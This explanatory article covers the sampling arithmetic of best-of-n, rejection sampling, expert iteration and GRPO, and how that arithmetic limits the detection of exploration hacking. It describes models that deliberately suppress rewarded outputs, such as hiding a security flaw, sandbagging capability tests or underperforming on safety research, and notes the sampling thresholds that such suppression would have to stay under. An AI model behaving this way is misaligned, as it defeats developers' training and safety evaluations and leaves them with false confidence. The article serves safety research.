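# Best-of-n and rejection sampling when a model suppresses the outputs that would be rewarded

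## What are best-of-n, rejection sampling and expert iteration, and how can a model suppress an output?

Best-of-n, rejection sampling and expert iteration improve a language model's results by generating many outputs and keeping those that score best. Best-of-n selects outputs while the model is in use. In rejection sampling and expert iteration, the developer selects outputs during training and then trains the model on them. The methods are simple and widely used. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the projects that relied on rejection sampling.

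All of these methods select from outputs that the model generates. If the model gives a good output almost no probability, that output will almost never be sampled and scored. This is usually an efficiency problem, but it becomes a safety problem if a model could deliberately lower the probability of particular outputs so that training fails to change it or a test fails to reveal what it can do.

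### Policy, samples and scorer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, researchers call this distribution a policy. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write it as π(a | x), the probability of response a given prompt x. One complete output drawn from the policy is a sample, or rollout, and n is the number of samples drawn for one prompt. Developers often change how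 tokens are drawn, for instance by raising the "temperature", which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens. The distribution the samples actually come from, called the proposal distribution, can therefore differ from the unmodified policy.

The scorer is whatever assigns the reward, such as an answer key, a set of software tests, another language model acting as judge, or a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an output is).

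A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 rolls. How many are left? The correct answer is 25. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems much like this one. Every final answer in it is an integer, so a computer can check it by exact matching. The target output is the one the scorer would reward and the developer wants to find. Here, it is any solution that ends in 25. Many different wordings do, each with a tiny probability. The sum of these probabilities is the hit probability p, the chance that one sample is a target output, or "hit".

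Suppose the model writes eight solutions. Three end in 25, two in 143 (the model added the 59 instead of subtracting it), two in 24 and one in 19.

### The procedures on one problem

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines best-of-n as drawing candidates from a reference model and returning the one with the highest reward predicted by a learned reward model. In the baker's problem, the user sees one solution and the other seven are discarded. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so if the user asks the same question the next day, p is the same and the search starts again.

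The quality of the result depends on the scorer as well as the samples. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been trained on worked solutions. It solved 41% of GSM8K test problems with a single answer, 54% when a reward model chose among 96 samples per problem, and 72% when the true answers were used to choose among the same number of samples. So for roughly 18% of the problems, at least one sample was correct but the reward model chose a wrong one. More samples do not fix this and can make it worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes how a reward model's errors on unusual outputs can lead best-of-n to return a response with a high predicted reward but poor actual quality. Scoring with an answer key avoids this problem but requires knowing the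 answers already, so best-of-n with a key is mostly useful for measuring a model, as in capability tests.

Rejection sampling keeps every solution that passes a check, rather than only the one with the highest score. Here it keeps the three solutions that end in 25 and discards the other five. Lambert explains that the name comes from computational statistics, where one draws samples from a convenient distribution and discards those that fail a check. In work on language models, the term usually also covers fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the weights to make the surviving solutions more probable. After fine-tuning, p should be higher for the baker's problem and may also be higher for similar problems.

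Expert iteration repeats a cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning, with each new round sampling from the improved model. Xiong and colleagues treat "rejection sampling" as another name for a method that runs this whole loop, but it is clearer to keep that term for the selection step and call the loop expert iteration. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions for each of 7,118 training problems, filtered them by final answer, fine-tuned on the survivors and did this five times. That comes to about 683,000 samples a round and 3.4 million over the run. The term "sampling budget", N, refers to this kind of total. When they started from a model that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt, the error rate on test problems fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, with answers chosen by majority vote over 96 samples in both cases.

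In each round of that experiment, Uesato and colleagues restarted fine-tuning from the original weights, and Havrilla and colleagues did the same. Only the selected solutions carried over from one round to the next, and these could not include a solution that the model never wrote. Training data drawn from the model being trained is called on-policy data, while solutions written by people or other models are off-policy data.

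Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm now commonly used to train models for reasoning, draws a group of samples for each prompt in the same way but discards none of them. It gives each sample a weight, called an advantage, by subtracting the group's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average for the eight solutions is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. The difference in results between GRPO and expert iteration can be modest. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 23.6% on three mathematics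 benchmarks before training, 52.3% after a plain version of expert iteration, and 56.3% after GRPO.

Suppose that all eight solutions are wrong. Best-of-n still returns the one that the reward model ranks highest. Rejection sampling keeps nothing, so expert iteration has nothing from this problem to train on. Under GRPO, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's lead over a plainer algorithm to the fact that it ignores such prompts, because training on prompts with only wrong answers did harm. But if the model is suppressing right answers it could give, GRPO also ignores the prompts where the developer most needs training to change its behavior.

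### When a model holds back what it knows

*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a 2025 analysis by Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the standard illustration, which is hypothetical. During its initial training, a model learns from an operating system's source code and discovers a security flaw that nobody else knows about. Later, the developer trains it with a reward for breaking into a machine that runs the system. The model would rather keep the flaw secret, perhaps because it expects to need it one day. As long as its reasoning reliably leads to that decision, no sample mentions the flaw, so the training has nothing to reinforce. The example is simple because it involves a single fact that the model either uses or does not.

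This behaviour is called exploration hacking. In reinforcement learning, "exploration" means trying different actions to see which ones earn reward. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, by Ryan Greenblatt, describes a model that intentionally puts very low probability on actions that would do well, so that they are never sampled and reinforced. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence what the training produces. Its formal definition starts from a set of policies that the developer hopes training will reach, such as all those whose average reward exceeds some level. The target outputs for a prompt are those that at least one of these policies would produce with substantial probability. A policy outside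 the set is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions.

One is systematic under-sampling, in which the policy gives the target outputs extremely low probability on a non-negligible part of the training prompts, so the samples collected for training rarely include them. Jang and colleagues don't quantify "extremely low". The threshold depends on how many samples the developer draws, because n samples will usually miss an output whose probability is far below 1/n.

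The other condition is latent capability: the model must be able to produce the target outputs. Jang and colleagues accept either of two signs of this. One is that the same model produces the outputs with a probability well above zero on a prompt with a similar meaning. The other is that a small change to the weights yields a model that produces them on the original prompts. They present both as heuristics and ask for better ones, which seems right, because both depend heavily on what counts as "similar" or "small". A sufficiently helpful rewording can give the answer away, and a large enough change to the weights amounts to teaching the model to produce the outputs.

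The two conditions distinguish suppression from inability, but neither requires a motive. Read literally, they also cover a model that avoids an output as a side effect of its training. Only the word "strategically" in the informal definition excludes such a model.

That leaves three explanations for a rare output, which the security flaw can illustrate. First, the model may not have noticed the flaw. It still gives the text of a working attack some probability above zero, as it does any string of tokens, but it would produce that text only by accident. Second, the model may have noticed the flaw, but ordinary training has made it unlikely to say so. The developer may have taught it to decline requests for attacks, or earlier rounds of training may have narrowed the range of things it tries. Xiong and colleagues observed such narrowing when training on correct samples alone quickly reduced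 both the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and its exploration. Third, the model may have noticed the flaw and be avoiding it on purpose. A suppressed output is one that the model could produce but gives very low probability, and either the second or the third explanation may account for it.

Suppose each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being a working attack, whichever explanation is true. Fewer than one in ten thousand batches of 96 samples will then contain one. The developer sees 96 failures and a reward of zero, which gives no information about the cause.

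A model's failed attempts may show whether it is suppressing a capability. Jang and colleagues built "locked models", which are deliberately trained to hide a capability so that researchers can test ways of recovering it. They had another language model read the code and short justification from each attempt, without the private reasoning, and rate how suspicious the attempt looked. The ratings reliably separated the locked models from smaller models that scored about as badly because they could do no better. However, the locked models had learned a narrow habit of writing code with subtle bugs, and Jang and colleagues call for experiments with stealthier ones. A model that never mentions a security flaw would leave less evidence that it was hiding something.

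Suppression can be complete or partial. Jang and colleagues distinguish complete under-exploration, in which the reward stays flat and the run looks like a failure, from partial forms, in which the model lets its reward rise but still avoids certain outputs. For example, it might improve enough to look like an ordinary learner but stay below the level that would trigger a safety measure. A related term is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. When the evaluation includes reinforcement learning, a model can sandbag by exploration hacking.

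### Why developers care

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Asking the model directly can understate its ability, so some developers first use reinforcement learning to bring out whatever ability it has. Jang and colleagues note that if a dangerous ability fails to appear even then, the case for the model's safety becomes stronger. This inference assumes that the training would have found the ability if it existed. A model that suppressed the relevant outputs would produce the same flat reward curve as one that lacked the ability, and the extra training would leave the developer with misplaced confidence in its safety.

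The other main concern is that a model may deliberately underperform on useful work. Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to do part of the research, and a model whose aims conflict with its developer's has a reason to do that research badly. Shlegeris and Stastny add that deliberate failure would also do harm when a model monitors other models for sabotage, or generates the data or rewards used to train later models. In all of these jobs, the developer needs training to bring out good performance, and a model that keeps its better outputs from the scorer makes that harder.

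Redwood Research distinguishes a model that hides an ability it has from one that avoids learning an ability it could acquire. The security flaw is an example of the first case, which is also the one that capability tests mostly concern. Research skill may be closer to the second, since a model might avoid trying approaches that would make it a better researcher. The damage is different in the second case because a model can't use a skill it never acquired against its developer. The formal definition of exploration hacking also fits the second case less well. Jang and colleagues count interference with learning new skills among the risks of exploration hacking, but their second condition requires that the capability already be latent in the model, which is hard to claim for a skill that would take long training to build.

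## Why do n samples reach only outputs with probability above roughly 1/n?

The chance of finding a target output depends on two numbers, the hit probability p and the number of samples n. Take one prompt and a fixed policy. One sample misses with probability 1 − p. The policy draws each sample afresh, so the samples are independent and all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

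1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is far below 1/n, the chance of at least one hit is almost exactly np, so doubling the number of samples doubles the chance. It never exceeds np, because adding up the n separate chances counts a batch with two hits twice. At p = 1/n, the policy produces one hit per batch on average, but some batches contain several hits and others none. The chance of at least one hit is then 63.4% for n = 96, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as n grows.

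To keep the chance of missing an output of probability p down to δ, a developer needs about ln(1/δ)/p samples, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is 0.7/p samples for a 50% chance of drawing the output at least once, 3/p for 95% and 4.6/p for 99%. The table applies the formula to batches of 96 samples, the number Uesato and colleagues drew for each problem, and batches of 1,024.

| Hit probability p | Chance of a hit in 96 samples | Chance of a hit in 1,024 samples | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
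|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 62% | over 99.9% | 300 | 460 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.2% | 64% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.96% | 9.7% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.096% | 1.0% | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0096% | 0.10% | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00096% | 0.010% | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000096% | 0.0010% | 300 million | 460 million |

The chance of sampling an output falls gradually as its probability p drops below 1/n. An output with probability 1/(10n) still appears in 9.5% of batches of n samples, and one with probability 1/(100n) appears in 1%. In this range, each tenfold drop in p reduces the chance of success about tenfold, and the developer would need about ten times as many samples to make up for it.

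The same formula limits what a developer can conclude from a failed search. If all n samples miss, the developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n, or about 3.1% for 96 samples. So 96 misses barely distinguish a model that would exploit the security flaw once in a thousand attempts from one that never would. Showing that p is below one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million misses in a row.

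### Why best-of-n cannot multiply a probability by more than n

The calculation above assumes that the scorer always ranks a hit first. Even without that assumption, best-of-n cannot raise the probability of any output by more than a factor of n.

Let π(y) be the policy's probability of output y. Best-of-n can return y only if y is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − π(y))ⁿ, at most nπ(y). This bound does not depend on the scorer, so it holds whether a reward model, an answer key or a human expert picks from the batch. It also holds for any set of outputs, with the set's total probability in place of π(y).

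Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for the case in which no two outputs earn the same reward. Let F(y) be the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best score in a batch is no higher than y's score only if all n samples score no higher, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the case in which all n score strictly lower leaves the probability that best-of-n returns y:

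F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

The difference between F(y) and F⁻(y) is π(y). The expression therefore factors into π(y) times a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so it is again at most nπ(y). The sum is close to n only when all its terms are close to 1, which requires y to score higher than nearly everything else the policy writes.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) assume in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that rewards vary continuously. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of an output y by nQⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of the policy's outputs that score lower than y. With n = 8, the very best output becomes eight times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile 3.8 times as likely, and an output at the median about one sixteenth as likely. Best-of-n therefore makes mediocre outputs much rarer, but it can raise a suppressed output's very small probability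 by at most a factor of n.

The bound applies only to selection. Fine-tuning on the selected outputs adjusts weights that affect many outputs, so it can change an output's probability by more or less than a factor of n.

### KL divergence and win rate

Researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a method has moved a policy. For a new policy q and an original policy π, it is the average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over outputs y drawn from q, measured in nats. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as q concentrates on outputs that π rarely produces. Best-of-n multiplies any output's probability by at most n, so the logarithm is at most ln n, and so is its average.

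The multiplier nQⁿ⁻¹ gives a sharper figure. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln Q. Under best-of-n, Q behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which the literature usually writes with "log". For n = 1,024 it is 6.93 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats.

The other common measure is the win rate, the chance that the best-of-n output scores higher than one fresh sample from the original policy. In a ranking of all n + 1 samples, the fresh one is equally likely to take any place, so it comes first with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). That is 89% for n = 8, 99% for n = 96 and 99.9% for n = 1,024.

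A high win rate doesn't mean that best-of-n is likely to find rare outputs. Best-of-96 can beat a single sample 99% of the time and still find a one-in-a-million output in fewer than one batch in ten thousand. Gui and colleagues show that no policy with the same KL divergence improves on the win rate of best-of-n by as much as one percentage point, and Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate when the reward model is accurate in pairwise comparisons. Both results are about beating the model's usual outputs, which an attempt to break into the machine can easily do without using the secret flaw.

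Beirami and colleagues showed that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though many papers have treated it as the exact value. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n samples are bad, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the divergence approaches that of a policy that always gives the good output, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,024 and grows without limit.

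How much this matters depends on how the policy spreads its probability across outputs. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is now the largest probability of any single output. If no output has a probability above 10⁻⁹, the gap at n = 1,024 is at most about 0.002 nats. Gui and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the work, defend the formula as nearly exact for language models because any one complete text is so improbable.

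That defence assumes that every output has its own reward, but an answer key gives many outputs the same one. In the baker's problem, every solution that ends in 25 earns 1 and every other solution earns 0. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it shifts probability from wrong solutions to right ones but keeps the proportions within each group the same. The divergence therefore cannot exceed ln(1/p), where p is the total probability of the right solutions, however many wordings there are and however improbable each one is. With p = 3/8, the limit is 0.98 nats. The formula can therefore be badly wrong for pass/fail scoring, which is usual in reasoning tasks and capability tests, whenever hits are common. It is also wrong when hits are rare compared with 1/n, because in nearly every batch all the outputs tie at zero and best-of-n barely changes the policy.

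The quantity ln(1/p) is also the exact divergence of a policy that produces only hits, in their original proportions. Statisticians call this conditioning on the target set, and it multiplies the probability of each hit by 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁶, the divergence is 13.8 nats. The formula for best-of-n reaches this value when n is about 2.7 million, close to the 3/p in the table. Since the best-of-n divergence grows with the logarithm of n, each further 2.3 nats takes ten times as many samples.

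KL divergence alone understates how hard it is to reach a suppressed output. Suppose a policy raises the probability of that one-in-a-million output to 1% and scales down all the others proportionally. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08 nats, because the divergence is an average and the outputs that make up the other 99% have hardly changed in probability. Best-of-1,024 can diverge from the original by about 70 times as much, but it still cannot raise the output's probability above about 0.1%, because best-of-n can multiply a probability by at most n, which is the tighter limit for a suppressed output.

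### The cost of waiting for a hit

Best-of-n fixes the number of samples in advance, whereas with rejection sampling a developer can keep drawing until an output passes. Suppose each draw passes with probability p. The first draw is always made, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts again, so the expected number of draws E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The actual number varies widely. Half of all searches end within 0.7/p draws, while one in twenty needs more than 3/p. Rejection sampling saves effort on easy prompts but little on hard ones, and a developer who does not know p cannot tell whether a long search is unlucky or hopeless.

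Statisticians use rejection sampling more generally, to imitate a whole distribution. If the developer wants outputs distributed as q and the model samples from π, the method uses a constant M at least as large as q(y)/π(y) for every output y. It draws y from π and keeps it with probability q(y)/(Mπ(y)). The outputs it keeps follow q exactly, and each takes M draws on average. The smallest possible M is 1/p, as before, when q is the policy restricted to hits, and at most n when q is the best-of-n distribution. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* finds that limiting the chance of getting no output to δ takes about M ln(1/δ) draws, and the same logarithm produced the 3/p and 4.6/p above.

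The size of M depends on how far the target departs from the model's own distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a distribution that weights each output by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, M can be as large as e¹⁰, about 22,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, for which M is only of the order of 1/β, here about 10. This target takes far fewer samples because it raises no output's probability by more than a factor of about 10, so a one-in-a-million output can become no more common than about one in a hundred thousand.

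At the other extreme, as the penalty approaches zero, all the weight goes to the single output with the highest reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that n must then exceed 1/p, where p is that output's probability. In its toy example with three outputs, the best has a probability of 5%, and best-of-n falls visibly short of the ideal trade-off between reward and divergence until n is about 50. At that n, which equals 2.5/p, the hit formula gives a 92% chance of drawing the best output at least once.

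### What coverage theory adds

Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 express these limits in terms of coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model gives to good outputs. They define "good" by reference to a comparator, an imagined policy that does well on the task. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the comparator's probability for an output and the starting model's. This is the constant M from rejection sampling. The paper informally describes it as the number of responses one must draw before a high reward appears by chance. If the comparator produces only hits, in the same proportions as the starting model, the coefficient is 1/p.

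One very rare output can make that maximum enormous even if the comparator seldom produces it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore use a coverage profile, which is the chance that an output drawn from the comparator is at least N times as probable under the comparator as under the starting model. Their N is a number of attempts at one prompt, not a sampling budget. They prove two results about best-of-n.

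- If the profile at M is no more than one half, then 2M ln(1/ε) samples bring the average reward to within ε plus the profile of what the comparator earns.
- For any number of samples N, there is some pass/fail reward on which best-of-N falls short of the comparator by at least half the profile at 2N. The proof rewards exactly those outputs that are at least 2N times too rare in the starting model, then applies the factor-of-n bound to them.

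The words "there is some reward" matter because poor coverage of one route is harmless if the scorer also accepts a route the model samples often enough. Suppose the comparator breaks into the machine by an ordinary method half the time and by the secret flaw the other half, while the model attempts these with probabilities of 1% and one in a million. A batch of 1,000 samples will almost never include an attack that uses the flaw, so best-of-n almost always fails if the scorer rewards only those attacks. If the scorer rewards any successful break-in, the developer will not notice the problem, because about ten samples per batch will use the ordinary method.

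A model's general quality does not reliably predict its coverage. Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs, and found that the KL divergence between the training data and the model fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large numbers of attempts, coverage predicted whether best-of-n would succeed better than KL divergence did. However, a developer usually can't compute coverage, because that requires knowing the comparator's probabilities.

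Some lower bounds in this literature apply only to best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that, with a coverage coefficient of C, the loss from failing to draw good outputs shrinks like e^(−n/C), which matches (1 − p)ⁿ when C is 1/p. The loss from scorer error can grow with n, but this growth is specific to best-of-n, since a more careful selection algorithm avoids it.

Cleverer selection cannot get around the 1/n limit. Sriraman and Block consider algorithms that can only sample from a fixed model and look up each sample's reward. Even with a perfect scorer, any such algorithm needs on the order of M samples when the target outputs have a total probability of 1/M. Until it draws its first target output, the algorithm has only the scores of misses, and in the worst case these carry no information about where the targets are.

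Foster and colleagues also consider whether an algorithm could do better by updating the model as it goes. In their strongest setting, the algorithm may sample from any policy in a family, not just from the starting model. They construct a problem with a single hidden good response, to which the starting model gives a low probability. The algorithm can try one policy after another until it finds one that favours the response, but the number of policies to try grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters. Or it can draw about as many samples from the starting model as the coverage coefficient requires. The theorem shows that the algorithm must do about as much work as the less demanding of these two strategies, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty, unless it looks up the rewards of a sizeable fraction of all possible outputs.

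This worst-case result shows that updating the model does not remove the limit in general. It covers a simplified family of policies, roughly a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. The limit may not always apply in full to reinforcement learning on a real network, since real problems often have partial successes that point toward better ones. The theory for GRPO is unsettled, and Chen and colleagues report only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

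Foster and colleagues also distinguish the number of samples an algorithm needs from the number of scores. An algorithm that only samples from its current policy and learns from the rewards can need as many scores as the coverage coefficient. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out unfamiliar outputs can need a number of scores that does not depend on coverage. This helps when scores are hard to get, for instance when human experts have to check proofs. It does not reduce the number of samples needed to generate the output in the first place, which is the obstacle when a model is suppressing it.

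All of these theorems assume that the developer learns about the model by drawing complete outputs from it. They don't cover changes to the proposal distribution, such as a different prompt or a partly written solution, because these change p. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* leaves open whether access to the model's internal representations would allow better algorithms. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under an extra assumption about the best policy, an algorithm that explores step by step depends on the coverage of individual tokens rather than whole outputs. This can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. If an attack consists of three steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, the probability of the complete attack is one in a million. A developer who could recognise each correct step and resume from it would need about 300 draws.

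### One prompt and a whole run

So far p has been the hit probability for a single prompt, but a training run spreads its sampling budget N over many prompts, often using each several times. If every prompt gets the same number of samples, the expected number of hits in the run is N times the average hit probability. As long as the hit probabilities are small and the policy stays fixed, the chance of at least one hit in the run follows the earlier formula, with N in place of n and the average hit probability in place of p. The threshold for a hit anywhere in the run is therefore an average hit probability of about 1/N, compared with a hit probability of about 1/n for a given prompt.

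These can differ greatly. Uesato and colleagues used 7,118 problems with n = 96, and N reached 3.4 million over five rounds. Suppose each sample had a one-in-a-million chance of being a hit, for every problem and in every round. A given problem would receive 480 samples over the five rounds and have a 0.05% chance of a hit, but the chance of a hit on at least one problem would be about 50% after the first round and 97% after the fifth.

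The threshold depends on the purpose of sampling. For someone using best-of-n to answer a question, it is 1/n, because a rewarded output on another person's question doesn't help them. For a test of whether a model can ever do something, it is 1/N, where N is the total number of attempts across all test prompts. For training, it is between the two, because a rewarded output on one prompt improves performance on others only if what the model learns generalizes to them.

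Putting an average p across prompts into the hit formula overstates how quickly success on individual prompts will rise with n, and the error grows with the spread between prompts. For example, two models can both have an average hit probability of 10⁻⁴, one with that probability on every problem and the other with 1% on one problem in a hundred and zero on the rest. Both produce about 68 hits in a round of 683,000 samples. With more sampling, the first model would eventually get a hit on every problem, but the second can get hits on only one problem in a hundred.

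When a model suppresses target outputs, variation in its hit probability across problems helps the developer. Suppose the hit probability is 10⁻⁸ on 99% of the 7,118 problems but 10⁻³ on the other 71, perhaps because their wording differs. A batch of 96 samples on one of those 71 problems still contains no hit nine times out of ten. Over the whole round, though, the 71 problems yield about seven hits, while all the others together yield less than a hundredth of one. A model can meet Jang and colleagues' definition of exploration hacking by under-sampling on only some of the prompts. Keeping hits out of the run altogether is far more demanding, because the hit probability must stay well below 1/N when averaged over all prompts, including those where suppression is weak.

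## Can repeated rounds of sampling and training reach rarer outputs?

Expert iteration updates the policy between rounds, so the hit probability p can grow during a run, and in theory it grows very fast. Anthony, Tian and Barber described expert iteration in 2017, and Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop to language-model reasoning in *STaR* (2022).

In an idealised version, each round trains the policy to match its own best-of-n distribution exactly. If the scorer ranks every hit above every miss, best-of-n returns a hit whenever the batch contains one, so one round raises the hit probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100 and a starting probability of 10⁻⁶, the hit probability is about 10⁻⁴ after one round, 10⁻² after two and 0.63 after three.

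The growth is so steep because each round raises the chance of a miss to the power n. That chance starts at 1 − p, falls to (1 − p)ⁿ after one round, and is (1 − p) raised to the power nᵗ after t rounds. Three rounds with n = 100 therefore have the same effect as best-of-1,000,000, apparently with only 300 samples.

Repeated rounds can't reliably reach rarer outputs, because the developer trains on a finite number of draws from the best-of-n distribution. Suppose the policy produces a rewarded output with probability p = 10⁻⁶, and the first round draws 10,000 samples in 100 batches of 100. There is a 99% chance that none of the samples is a rewarded output. The winners of the 100 batches are then only the best of the unrewarded outputs, and training on them does not raise p. In the other 1% of runs, usually one of the 100 winners is a rewarded output, and a policy that learns to imitate the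 winners ends the round with p at about 1%. The average of p over all runs is therefore about 10⁻⁴, as the formula predicts, but hardly any single run ends up near that average.

The first hit takes about 1/p samples, here a million, whether the developer draws them in one round or in a hundred rounds of 10,000. Iteration pays off only afterwards. With p at 1%, the next 10,000 samples contain about 100 hits and 63% of the batches have at least one. One further round makes hits nearly certain. Without any training, those 100 hits would have cost about 100 million samples. (This assumes that the policy reproduces the share of hits in its training data, which may fail for a model that suppresses them on purpose.)

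### The same arithmetic for GRPO

GRPO also has to wait for a first rewarded output, because a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. Jang and colleagues point out that a policy that has become deterministic produces such groups on every prompt, because it generates the same output n times.

If one sample in the group earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. The successful sample's advantage is its reward minus the average, (n − 1)/n, divided by the standard deviation, or √(n − 1). Each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). The table shows how the advantage of a lone success and the chance of any success in the group depend on n.

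| Group size n | Advantage of a lone success | Chance of a hit, p = 10⁻² | Chance of a hit, p = 10⁻⁴ | Chance of a hit, p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 7.7% | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| 16 | 3.9 | 15% | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
| 96 | 9.7 | 62% | 0.96% | 0.0096% |
| 512 | 22.6 | 99.4% | 5.0% | 0.051% |

GRPO averages over the group, so the effect of a single success on the update in a group of n samples is about √(n − 1)/n, which is 0.33 for a group of 8 and 0.04 for a group of 512. A rare success gets a large weight relative to the other samples in its group, but this weighting doesn't make the model more likely to produce the first success.

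*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a run needs before the policy changes for good. The models play text puzzles in a small artificial world where a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works, so a good player switches after two or three failures. The researchers trained tiny models from scratch, most with about 10 million parameters, on 9 million games they had written themselves. This let them set how often the training data showed the switch and compute exactly how often the model would make it and win. They then ran a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

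Across 400 runs, the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch, computed before training, predicted well whether a run would learn to switch. About one run in ten learned to switch when the expected number was 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

If p is far below 1/n, a group almost never contains two hits, so the number of successful groups is about the number of hits, N times p, whatever the group size. A 50% chance of learning would then take about 35/p samples, fifty times the 0.7/p needed for a 50% chance of at least one hit. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world, though, and a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold.

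Group size matters when successful attempts are concentrated on a few prompts, as they are here because switching succeeds only where the lock has changed. With 102,400 attempts in all, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems, and a second success in the same group added little.

Some runs failed because they had too few attempts. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. At one in 232, with four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the predicted 15.1. With the same total number of attempts, one uninterrupted run succeeded for 9 of 10 seeds, while eight shorter runs, each starting from the original model, succeeded at least once for only 3 of 10.

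The unsuccessful runs also show that p can fall during training. The key still opened most chests and earned rewards, so training reinforced its use and cut the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. When a model has another way to earn reward, further training can make a rare output rarer, and 1/p then underestimates the wait.

### Partial rewards

The 1/p argument assumes that all misses earn the same reward and that what the policy learns elsewhere doesn't change p. Training often breaks both assumptions, and it can then reach outputs that sampling alone would not.

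Suppose a scorer runs each program through three groups of tests. 1% of the policy's programs pass the first group, and a program that passes one group has a 1% chance of passing the next. A program therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three. If the reward is all-or-nothing, 1,500 samples have only a 0.15% chance of including a rewarded program.

Now suppose the scorer gives a point for each group of tests. About five of the first 500 samples earn a point. If training on these makes the policy pass the first group almost every time, about five of the next 500 samples will pass two groups. After training on those, about five of the last 500 will pass every test. Each round has a 0.7% chance of finding nothing, so all three rounds succeed about 98% of the time, using the same 1,500 samples in total.

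Repeated rounds can reach rarer outputs only if a policy trained to pass one group of tests sometimes passes the next. Training could just as easily teach the policy a shortcut that passes the first group but doesn't help with the next. In the earlier example of the secret security flaw, repeated rounds don't help if every attempt that avoids the flaw earns no reward, but they can help when programs are nearly correct. Redwood Research notes that when a mediocre output closely resembles an excellent one, making the first more likely can accidentally make the second more likely too.

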